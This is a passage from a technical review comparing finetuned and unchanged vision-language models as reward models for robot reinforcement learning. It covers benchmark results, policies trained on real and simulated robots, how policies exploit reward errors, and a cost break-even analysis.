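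Small differences on this benchmark shouldn't carry much weight. When Memmel and colleagues reduced reasoning from medium to low, Describe and Assess scored higher with three of four Gemini models, in one case rising from 0.517 to 0.609. They take this as evidence that the method doesn't depend on long reasoning. It also shows that changing a setting that ought to matter little can move τ by as much as 0.09, more than GPT-6 Astra's lead over Robometer.

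TOPReward's scores reportedly fell as the base model became more capable. The evidence is mixed, since the larger Qwen3-VL did worse than the smaller one on some tests and better on others. A method that reads word probabilities depends on how the model was trained to answer as well as on what it can recognize visually, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily make the method more accurate.

Developers can also repeat the finetuning on newer open models. If better base models were making finetuning redundant, its benefit should shrink as the base model improves. From the 4-billion- to the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the benefit grew from 0.187 to 0.227 on the whole benchmark, but shrank from 0.123 to 0.079 on RoboArena, which contains real failures. Two model sizes from one family are too few to show whether finetuning is becoming redundant, and the answer so far depends on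 which failures one counts.

Because users can finetune only open models, they must often choose between a small open model finetuned on robot data and a large closed model without that training. The small model can match or beat much larger ones on tasks close to its training data. On unfamiliar tasks that depend on reading or counting, the evidence suggests that the large model is more accurate if the prompt counters its tendency to report success.

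## Policies trained on each kind of reward

A benchmark tests a reward model on episodes recorded in advance. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the episodes, and each update makes the highly rewarded ones more common. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of failure, the benchmark may contain hardly any examples of it, but the policy can find and repeat it.

The strict detector from the earlier example rewarded 30 successes and 19 failures in 1,000 episodes. Those 19 failures could all be the same mistake, such as holding an object just above its target, which the detector accepts every time. If each new policy copies the rewarded episodes in proportion to how often they occurred, the success rate rises from 5% to 61% in the first round, which on its own would suggest that the detector works well. In the next three rounds it falls to 49%, 36% and 25%, because the detector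 accepts the mistake more reliably than it accepts a real success.

Ruling this out requires training policies and checking them with something other than the reward model. Few researchers have done so for finetuned and unchanged models side by side, and their results also depend on the learning algorithm and on what the policy could do at the start of training.

### Accuracy and policy success in simulation

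Lee and colleagues measured how closely a reward model's accuracy is linked to the success of policies trained on its scores in three simulated manipulation tasks. They saved versions of a Qwen2.5-VL model at different stages of finetuning and included the unchanged base model. They measured each version's average error on held-out episodes, then trained policies on its scores until the policies stopped improving. The correlation between accuracy and policy success was 0.83.

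With a correlation of 0.83, accuracy would account for about 69% of the variation in success in a linear fit (0.83²), so benchmarks are a reasonable way to narrow down the options. But the versions all came from the same base model and probably had similar weaknesses. Two models from different developers can have the same average error and misclassify quite different failures as successes. The held-out episodes also came from the tasks that the policies were learning, while someone with a new task has to rely on results from other tasks and often other robots.

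The learning algorithm may also have made the reward model harder to exploit. Lee and colleagues used DSRL, which starts with a diffusion policy, a network trained on demonstrations to turn random noise into robot actions. DSRL freezes this network and trains a second policy to choose the noise. The robot can therefore take only actions that the frozen network could have produced, which probably keeps it out of many of the unusual states where a reward model is inaccurate.

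Accuracy also has to measure something relevant to the task. Jiang and colleagues retrained MineCLIP, the Minecraft reward model, with and without the filtering step that favours clips with a large view of the target. The model trained without this step was slightly better at matching clips with captions, picking the right caption first for 12.7% of clips compared with 12.4%. But halfway through their training, agents rewarded by this model succeeded at hunting a cow only 0.7% of the time, compared with 15.6% for agents rewarded by the other. By the end, the success rates were 12.1% and 17.3%, with standard errors above 10 points, so this is only weak evidence. Jiang and colleagues suggest that matching videos to text isn't quite suited to reinforcement learning. This is plausible, since the caption "hunting a cow" fits a distant cow about as well as a near one.

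### Real robots

Lee and colleagues then trained a real WidowX arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to open a drawer, again with DSRL. They compared three rewards, all given at the end of the episode. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 each gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows how often each policy succeeded in 20 attempts.

| Reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
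|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training with RoboReward clearly improved the robot's performance on both tasks. On the monkey task, the policy trained with RoboReward succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts and the one trained with Gemini's reward in 2, a difference unlikely to be chance. The policy trained with the human reward succeeded 15 times, but its lead over RoboReward could easily be luck. The attempts also measure only how well a finished policy performs. A second training run with the same reward might have produced a better or worse policy, and Lee and colleagues report no repeats.

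The conditions favored RoboReward. Both settings were new to it, but 3,826 of its training examples came from Bridge, a dataset recorded with the same type of arm, and the starting policy was also trained on Bridge. The model it was compared with was also less accurate on RoboRewardBench than GPT-5 mini and the unchanged Qwen3-VL 8B. Lee and colleagues didn't train the robot with rewards from either of these two, so the experiment shows that rewards from a finetuned model can train a real robot, but not how much of the improvement came from finetuning.

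Memmel and colleagues, also using DSRL, got the most striking robot result with an unchanged model. In their fruit-in-a-bowl experiment, success rose from 10% to 100% with Describe and Assess but ended at 5% with TOPReward. Both rewards come from unchanged models, so the result doesn't show how a finetuned one would have done.

Their other two robot experiments did include a finetuned reward model, Robometer, for comparison. In both, a two-armed robot learned from fixed recordings instead of live practice. In the first, the robot had to move a red book from a shelf to a grey box. The researchers recorded 50 good demonstrations, 50 clumsy ones and 50 failures, and used each reward model to estimate whether a stretch of actions led to more or less progress than the dataset average. The policy learned with this estimate as an extra input, which the researchers set to "better than average" at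 test time. A policy that only imitated the good and clumsy demonstrations succeeded 20% of the time. Describe and Assess raised the success rate by 80 percentage points, 15 points more than the other reward models did.

The second task was to pull out the book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and put it on the table. All 150 demonstrations finished the task, but 100 of them started by nudging or pulling out the wrong books. Each reward model selected the 35% of action stretches it scored as making the most progress, and a policy imitated only those. Describe and Assess led the other reward models by 45 points. The policy trained on its selections took 18.8 seconds on average in successful attempts, compared with 28.5 for a policy that imitated everything and learned the detours too. Robometer and TOPReward gave similar scores to the useful stretches and the detours.

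These results favour the unchanged model, but it again ran on a more capable base model than Robometer did, which helps it recognise a book by its title. More importantly, Memmel and colleagues compared their method with a finetuned model only for policies that learn from fixed recordings. Such policies have little opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Training inside a predicted video

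In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared finetuned and unchanged rewards by using them to train a policy. Their method, RAW-Dream, has the policy practise in video predicted by a world model rather than on a robot. A reward model labels each attempt a success or a failure. The policy makes eight attempts from each starting scene, and training shifts it towards those that scored above the group's average.

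The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes an image and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The researchers tested it on four groups of ten tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The world model had been trained on 90 other LIBERO tasks. Training on one demonstration of each new task gave the policy an average success rate of 43.4%. All further training used only videos predicted by the world model. The researchers then tested the policy in the real simulator, with 500 episodes per group. The table gives success rates in per cent.

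| Reward during practice | New arrangements | New objects | New goals | Long tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.6 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 20.2 | 43.4 |
| Unchanged Qwen3-VL | 64.0 | 46.0 | 56.8 | 30.8 | 49.4 |
| Unchanged Qwen3-VL with a second check | 65.8 | 47.2 | 60.2 | 35.8 | 52.3 |
| Robometer | 68.4 | 50.0 | 61.8 | 22.0 | 50.6 |
| Classifier trained on ten demonstrations | 50.6 | 23.2 | 37.2 | 15.6 | 31.7 |

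Without the second check, Qwen3-VL and Robometer are about level. When the researchers also trained the world model on the ten demonstrations, Qwen3-VL moved ahead, 54.5% to 53.2%. Robometer had the advantage of training data that included LIBERO recordings of these same tasks, so the researchers treated it as an upper reference point. Qwen3-VL had the advantage of size, with 8 billion parameters for two of the groups and 32 billion for the other two, compared with Robometer's 4 billion. Matching Robometer under these conditions is a good result for an unchanged model, but it doesn't show which would do better at the same size on tasks that neither had seen.

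The classifier made the policy worse than no practice at all. Wang and colleagues conclude that a general VLM is far more reliable than a reward model finetuned on a few examples. Their evidence is narrower than that, because the classifier is a finetuned version of VideoMAE, a network pretrained on video alone, rather than a VLM. It also receives a task number instead of an instruction. Its training data had ten demonstrations per group, all successful, so it included no failed attempts. The positive examples were the last moments of these demonstrations, and the negative ones were earlier moments or other tasks. At the original threshold of 0.9, the classifier rejected nearly everything, and at 0.5 it misjudged the imperfect videos from the world model. A VLM finetuned on a few hundred successes and failures might do much better, but RAW-Dream doesn't test one.

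The researchers also measured Qwen3-VL and Robometer on about 10,000 recordings per group from the real simulator. For this pair of models, the link between accuracy and policy success is weak. On the new goals, 61% of the episodes that Qwen3-VL accepted were real successes, compared with 28% for Robometer, which also missed more successes. Yet the policy trained with Robometer did better on those tasks, at 61.8% against 56.8%. With the world model that had seen the ten demonstrations, Qwen3-VL's policy was ahead by a similar margin.

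On the new objects, both reward models were more than 90% accurate by either measure, but neither improved the policy much. The world model had not been trained on these objects and predicted them badly, so the reward models were scoring videos of things that wouldn't have happened, a problem better rewards would not have fixed. After the world model trained on the ten demonstrations, success on the new objects rose to 56.4% with Qwen3-VL and 64.8% with Robometer.

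The second check is meant to catch such errors. A world model of this kind gradually turns random noise into video, so the same actions can lead to different videos. Whenever Qwen3-VL classifies an attempt as a success, the program replays the same actions with fresh noise and uses Qwen3-VL to check the new video. A cup that really lands in the pot should land there in both videos, while one that appears there through a glitch probably won't do so twice. If the replay counts as a failure, the program gives the attempt the average reward of the reliable attempts, so it has no effect on the policy. If more than two of the eight attempts fail the check, the program drops the whole group.

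The check added about 3 points on average and 5 on long tasks, where errors in the predicted video have more time to build up. It can't catch a mistake that Qwen3-VL makes consistently. For example, if the model accepts a cup held above the pot, it will probably accept the replay too.

RAW-Dream also trained a policy for a real robot arm on four tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a spoon in a bowl. The world model learned from large robot datasets and about four hours of a person moving objects around freely. The policy trained on three demonstrations per task, then practised in videos predicted by the world model, with the unchanged Qwen3-VL as its reward model. Its success rate rose from 50.0% to 71.7%, with 30 attempts per task. The gain was 30 percentage points on two tasks but only 10 on stacking blocks, or three more successes. The researchers tried no other reward model on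 the robot.

### Exploitation of finetuned and unchanged models

A policy can exploit a reward model even when the model was finetuned on the right kind of images. In one example from 2023, an agent trained with MineCLIP stared at the sky instead of hunting chickens. Agents did catch chickens after Jiang and colleagues trained the same network on better-matched clips, so the fault lay in the training data, not the network's design. Policies can also exploit unchanged models. In one case, the predicted reward for a robot arm kept rising although the arm never got the nut onto the peg.

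In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model under conditions that make exploitation much easier. Their policies start with random actions and learn only from the model's reward, without demonstrations or a success signal, so nothing keeps them close to sensible behaviour. The researchers ran 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot, with three training runs per simulated task and one per real task.

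The researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, is a finetuned Qwen3-VL 8B. At each time step, it receives the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous score, writes down what has changed, and gives a progress score from −100 to 100. Its training data includes 1.2 million written explanations for moments in about 41,000 robot videos, along with general exercises in spatial reasoning. To create examples of failure, the researchers inserted random movements into simulated demonstrations and reversed parts of real ones. Because the score makes up only a few words of each answer, ordinary finetuning puts little weight on it. The researchers therefore trained the model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it more the closer its score was to the correct one.

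Policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Policies trained with reward models that give a score without reasoning first, including Robometer, RoboReward and TOPReward, had success rates near zero on almost all tasks. The exception was Meta-World, where policies trained with Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND exceeded 40% on four tasks.

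The best reward model was finetuned, but the unchanged GPT-5 did better than the other finetuned models, so these results don't support a simple ranking of the two approaches. RoboReward was at a particular disadvantage because it scores whole episodes, and a robot that moves at random may get the lowest score every time. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, the policy already succeeded occasionally. RoboReward's disadvantage doesn't apply to Robometer, which scores every frame.

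To find out why policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success, the highest progress the reward model predicted in an episode, with true success, the highest true reward. If perceived success is high but true success is low, the policy has exploited the reward. If both are low, the reward model has correctly predicted little progress, but its rewards have given the policy too little guidance to improve.

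GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly because policies exploited their rewards, raising the predicted progress without completing the task. When SOLE-R1 failed, it more often gave low scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from. The comparison probably overstates exploitation somewhat, because the highest score in an episode may come from an error on a single frame that the policy hadn't learned to exploit. But that applies to all the models and wouldn't by itself explain why policies trained with GPT-5 failed on tasks that policies trained with SOLE-R1 learned.

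All the models repeatedly missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, and gave moderate scores when the gripper or object was only close to the right place. The third error is easy to exploit in this setup because the reward at each step is the progress score, scaled and capped, rather than the change in progress. A robot that holds a block near its target therefore earns a moderate reward at every step, much as an early MineCLIP agent earned rewards by staring at a portal.

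Schroeder and colleagues then removed parts of SOLE-R1's training. The version trained only on expert demonstrations and simple reversals caused much more exploitation, because it gave high scores to states that only looked close to the goal. Leaving out the general spatial reasoning exercises also increased exploitation. Without written reasoning, the model's scores hardly changed when something small but decisive happened, such as a gripper closing on a handle, so more policies failed for lack of guidance. Finetuning can therefore make exploitation more or less likely, depending largely on whether the data shows what failure looks like.

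The developers ran these tests themselves, and some details favour SOLE-R1. It was trained partly on simulated robots, while RoboReward was trained only on real ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and the researchers used the same fixed prompts for every task, so the results don't show how often a policy would exploit a newer model or a method like Describe and Assess.

On recorded episodes from the *Robometer* benchmark, Memmel and colleagues found that Describe and Assess with Gemini 3 Flash ranked attempts better than SOLE-R1 and about as well as Robometer. SOLE-R1 also counted a failed attempt to hit the Enter key as a success. Yet it could train policies from scratch on many tasks where Robometer could not. The two results come from rival groups that each found their own method best, so the contrast may be smaller than it appears. A benchmark that compares final scores is also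 weak evidence of whether intermediate scores can guide a robot learning from scratch.

Even SOLE-R1's rewards gave limited help to a pretrained policy on a long task in a cluttered scene with an ambiguous instruction. Steering the policy with these rewards raised its success rate from 2% to a median of 12%, while a reward for success alone didn't raise it.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1 when conditions change, and that a physical robot needs separate safety limits and monitoring. For a user with a new task, the easiest way to monitor the policy is to watch the highest-scoring episodes occasionally, since exploitation shows up there first. If most of them are failures, the reward model needs examples of that failure, a stricter prompt or a higher threshold. If they are real successes but rare, or if every episode gets nearly the same low score, the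 policy needs finer progress scores or a few demonstrations to start from. Stricter scoring would make either of these problems worse.

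## What each approach costs

Building a reward model for a new task takes money and time to collect and label data and to train the model, and every query (one request for a reward) takes computing power. Part of this work has to be repeated when the task, the robot or the base model changes. Using a VLM unchanged avoids most of the data and training costs, but it usually costs more per query because the VLMs that judge robots well without extra training are mostly large.

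### The break-even rule

Let F be the one-off cost of data and training, and q the number of queries a task needs. A query costs c_b with a large unchanged model and c_s with a small finetuned one. The unchanged model then costs q·c_b in total and the finetuned one costs F + q·c_s, so finetuning for a single task is cheaper when

F < q(c_b − c_s)

A model trained once and then used on n tasks has n times as many queries over which to recover its cost:

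F < n·q(c_b − c_s)

The number q has to include every training run, not just the one that worked. Rocamonde and colleagues trained four policies for each of the humanoid's poses, so each pose needed four times as many rewards as a single run.

Lee and colleagues released RoboReward's weights, so F is zero for anyone who downloads the model and uses it without further finetuning. That user only needs to compare the two query prices.

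The rule also assumes that both rewards are equally good, but a difference in quality can easily matter more than the price. Suppose an hour of supervised robot time costs $30 and one training run takes an hour. If the unchanged model's queries cost $3 per run and half the runs produce a usable policy, each usable policy costs $66 on average. If a finetuned model's queries cost $1 per run and 80% of its runs succeed, the average is about $39, which saves $27 per usable policy, or nine times the cost of the unchanged model's queries for one run.

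Memmel and colleagues measured what Describe and Assess costs per recording, averaged over 567 recordings. Their figures cover all the calls the method makes.

| Model | Cost | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.015 | 36.9 s | 11,177 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.035 | 23.7 s | 7,358 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.039 | 25.9 s | 8,842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.060 | 58.0 s | 10,843 |

Providers charge by the token, which is a piece of text or of an image. Queries don't reliably get cheaper as models improve. The newer Pro model costs 42% less per recording than the older one and takes less than half the time, but the newer Flash model costs 2.6 times as much as its predecessor.

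The examples below use the 3.5 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked attempts most accurately of the four. They also assume $1 per hour for a rented GPU and $30 per hour for a person's time, both illustrative round figures that readers can replace with real quotes.

### One score per episode on a real robot

Each robot training run by Lee and colleagues lasts 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per episode, so it needs at least 86 queries if the reward model scores every episode once. At 3.5 cents each, those 86 queries cost $3.01. Scoring the 20 attempts that the starting policy made before training began brings the total to $3.71.

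To be cheaper for this one run, finetuning would have to cost less than about $3, even if the finetuned model cost nothing to query. Xu and colleagues give a figure of eight hours for rival methods, and a LoRA run of that length would exceed $3 unless the GPU cost less than 38 cents an hour. Labels cost more than the training. If a person needs 30 seconds to watch and label an episode, 200 episodes take 100 minutes and cost $50. Adding $8 for the GPU brings F to $58, and finetuning becomes cheaper only from the 20th run of the same task.

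Even this estimate understates the cost of finetuning, because it leaves out the robot time needed to record 200 episodes, more than twice as many as the training run contains. It also leaves out the cost of querying the small model. A finetuned model with 8 billion parameters can score an episode in a second or so, but its GPU has to stay available while the robot works. If the run takes an hour, the GPU costs $1 however little it is used, or about 1.2 cents per query.

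At this scale, a person may be the best alternative to both kinds of model. Judging 86 episodes at ten seconds each takes 14 minutes and costs about $7. That is more than $3, but the difference is small compared with the cost of a failed run, and for many robots someone has to be there anyway to put the objects back. Automatic rewards save more when the robot can reset the scene itself and practise overnight.

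### A score for every frame in simulation

A simulated robot can practise much faster, and some algorithms need a reward at every step. The humanoid runs by Rocamonde and colleagues, for example, each took 10 million steps over 100,000 episodes. One GPU updated the policy, while rendering and CLIP ran on four NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPUs. CLIP scored the images in batches of 3,200, so a full run took 3,125 batches.

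The table estimates what the rewards for one such run would cost with different models. Describe and Assess scores about eight frames per query and fills in the rest, so its price per frame depends on how many frames each query covers. For the finetuned model, the estimate uses the 0.36 seconds per frame that Wu and colleagues reported for their 8-billion-parameter progress model. For CLIP, it uses the 5 milliseconds reported in *Reward-Zero*, although the largest CLIP models may be slower.

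| Reward model | Queries | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Describe and Assess, one query per frame | 10 million | $350,000 |
| Describe and Assess, eight frames per query | 1.25 million | $43,750 |
| Describe and Assess, one query per episode | 100,000 | $3,500 |
| Finetuned 8-billion-parameter model, every frame | 10 million | $1,000 |
| Unchanged CLIP, every frame | 10 million | $14 |

For the humanoid, unlike the real robot, finetuning is the cheaper option. If the large model scores eight frames per query, finetuning saves money as long as F is below $42,750, far more than the $58 in the robot example. At $58, finetuning would recover its cost after about 14,000 frames, or 140 episodes. If the large model sees each episode only once and a program interpolates the other scores, the margin shrinks to $2,500, but finetuning for one task is still cheaper.

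The rule compares a small finetuned model with a large unchanged one, but a small model can also be used unchanged, as in the last row. Training the humanoid to kneel with unchanged CLIP cost perhaps $14 of computing per run, and finetuning CLIP would not have made its queries any cheaper. When a small unchanged model gives a good enough reward, finetuning saves no money. When it doesn't, as with crossed arms, the choice is between finetuning the small model and paying for a large one, and in simulation finetuning costs far less.

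Time may be a tighter limit than money. At 0.36 seconds per frame, scoring 10 million frames takes 1,000 GPU-hours, or about 42 days on one GPU and ten on four. This gives users who need a reward at every step a reason to finetune a contrastive encoder rather than a generative model, or to score only some of the frames.

### What developers have spent on data and training

Labelling is often the largest single cost of a general reward model. Lee and colleagues describe RoboReward's labelling as deliberately expensive. The process calls GPT-5 mini several times for each successful video, and runs again if the resulting set of instructions is inconsistent.

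The total price of finetuning is not reported but can be roughly estimated. If labelling each of the 45,072 training examples cost as much as one Describe and Assess query, the labels would cost about $1,600. One annotator reviewed each test example, and 2,831 were kept. At 30 seconds each, reviewing those 2,831 would take nearly 24 hours and cost about $700. Finetuning went through the training data three times in batches of 32, or roughly 4,200 updates of the model.

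A model like this would have to be used in more than 500 robot runs, at $3 each, to recover the cost of its labels alone. That is a lot for one laboratory but not for a whole field, which is why releasing the weights matters so much. A single simulated run with rewards at every frame could recover the same amount.

Published figures for rival methods need checking before anyone puts them into the rule. Xu and colleagues write that general reward models rely on task-specific LoRA finetuning before use, and give eight hours on an RTX A6000 as an example. They cite both *Robometer* and RoboReward for this. But Lee and colleagues state that they did no further finetuning of RoboReward for their robot tests. *Robometer* can score recordings without LoRA, although LoRA greatly improved its rankings on one new dataset. Eight hours is a plausible estimate of the time needed to adapt a general model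 to a task, but not every user has to do this.

Xu and colleagues also write that SARM, the reward model for folding T-shirts, requires more than 200 hours of demonstrations. They seem to have mixed up two datasets. Chen and colleagues trained SARM on about 700 labelled recordings and then used it to weight 200 hours of demonstrations for the policy. The policy would have needed demonstrations with any reward model, so most of those hours don't belong in F.

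With FLORA, the method Xu and colleagues propose, a person spends about a minute marking the relevant objects for each kind of task. The search for a reward program then takes one to eight hours, mostly spent querying GPT-4.1 and tuning the program's constants. Eight hours is as long as the LoRA run that Xu and colleagues want to avoid, though they expect the search to get faster as language models get better at writing code.

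The experiments are more useful for showing the benefit of extra data. The first column of results gives the correlation between FLORA's ranking of attempts and the true ranking in the original scenes, and the second gives the same correlation after the researchers moved the objects and the gripper.

| Data | Original scenes | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|
| Three demonstrations | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Five demonstrations | 0.80 | 0.57 |
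| Ten demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Five demonstrations, stages labelled by a person | 0.84 | 0.68 |

When the objects had been moved, going from five demonstrations to ten barely helped, while better labels on the same five helped considerably. GPT-4.1 had labelled the stages with 84.7% accuracy, so an expert had room to improve on its labels. With so few recordings, careful labelling probably helps more than another hour of demonstrations.

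Some of the demonstrations can contain errors. On one task, FLORA ranked attempts about as well when three of the five demonstrations contained random errors. When all five did, the correlation in scenes with moved objects fell from 0.92 to 0.13. FLORA learns a program rather than finetuning a VLM, so these numbers may not apply exactly to finetuning.

The work by Du and colleagues illustrates how much the labelling cost of finetuning a VLM can vary. At 30 seconds each, labelling their 101,789 gear demonstrations would take about 850 hours and cost $25,000. Yet for half of the tasks, 100 to 200 episodes per task were nearly as good. It therefore makes sense to label a small set first, measure the accuracy, and label more only if it is too low.

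### Waiting for the score

If a robot has to wait for each query, the waiting time adds to the cost. Scoring 86 episodes one at a time takes 34 minutes with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If supervised robot time costs $30 an hour, 34 minutes of waiting costs $17, more than five times as much as the queries.

Most of this waiting is avoidable. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store the agent's experience and learn from it later, so the robot can start its next attempt while the VLM scores the last one. The number of rewards the system can produce per hour then matters more than how long each one takes. Long delays are still a problem when the policy changes quickly, or when the reward determines whether an episode ends.

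The reward model's design can also reduce computation. Because MineCLIP encodes each of its 16 frames separately, a program can store the encodings of the previous 15 and compute only the new one. This cuts the image encoding per step to a sixteenth. A model that processes all 16 frames together from the start can't reuse earlier computation so easily.

### Prompts and closed models

Using a model unchanged also has a one-off cost, P, for the time people spend on prompts. Finetuning for one task is therefore cheaper when F − P < q(c_b − c_s).

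P can be close to zero. Rocamonde and colleagues report that they used the first sentences they tried for their humanoid. But rewording a prompt can also take hours and achieve little, as it did for the poses that failed. Four hours of rewording at $30 an hour costs $120, about twice as much as the labels and LoRA run in the robot example. Setting a time limit in advance helps when a prompt doesn't work.

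A good prompt can work for many tasks, which spreads out the work of writing it, as with training a general reward model. In the prompts for Describe and Assess, only the instruction changes between tasks. But the prompts are long, and Memmel and colleagues had to write a different version for a benchmark with scores from 1 to 5.

Finetuning doesn't necessarily avoid prompt writing. When a VLM supplies the labels, developers write prompts for the labelling stage instead. RoboReward's labelling process needed a separate prompt for each step, and the checking prompt alone has rules for left and right, object names, colours and poor visibility.

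Both approaches also need someone to check the trained policy. Rocamonde and colleagues write that they could not study regularisation on the failed poses more thoroughly because human evaluation cost too much.

Many of the best unchanged models are closed, which has drawbacks besides the price per query. The provider decides which outputs a user can see, so users can't run *TOPReward* on the newer Gemini models. Memmel and colleagues add that closed models give users limited control and can answer the same query differently each time.

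The provider can also replace a model, so researchers record exact versions. Lee and colleagues, for example, list "GPT-5 mini (2025-08-07)" and mark two of their Gemini models as previews. A replacement isn't always a better reward model, as the RoboRewardBench results for GPT-5's successors show. If a provider withdraws the old version during a project, the user has to retest the prompt and any threshold, and rewards from before and after the change may not be comparable. Open weights, finetuned or not, stay the same for as long as the user keeps the file.

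### Repeating the work

| Change | Unchanged model | Model finetuned for one task | General reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | New description | New labels and training | New description |
| New robot, camera or room | Check on labelled episodes | Often new labels and training | Check, sometimes extra finetuning |
| New base model | Check, sometimes a new prompt | Training on the old labels | Training on the old labels |

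Checking Gemini 3.1 Pro on 40 episodes costs $1.40 for scoring and takes 20 minutes of labelling. The same labelled episodes can also test the next model, provided the policy hasn't started to fail in new ways.

For a single task, repeating the finetuning on a new base model costs less than the first finetuning because the labels can be reused. In the robot example, repeating the LoRA run would cost $8, compared with $58 the first time. For a general model trained on a million recordings, the computing costs far more, and users usually have to wait for the developers to retrain it.

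A change in the scene can require more work than a change of model, since the old labels may no longer match the camera's images. A reward that still works after such changes, like FLORA's program for opening boxes, saves the most work in these cases. If a finetuned model needs new labels after each change, it has to make up for the work of finetuning before the next one. If that takes 20 runs and somebody moves the camera every ten, finetuning takes more work than it saves.
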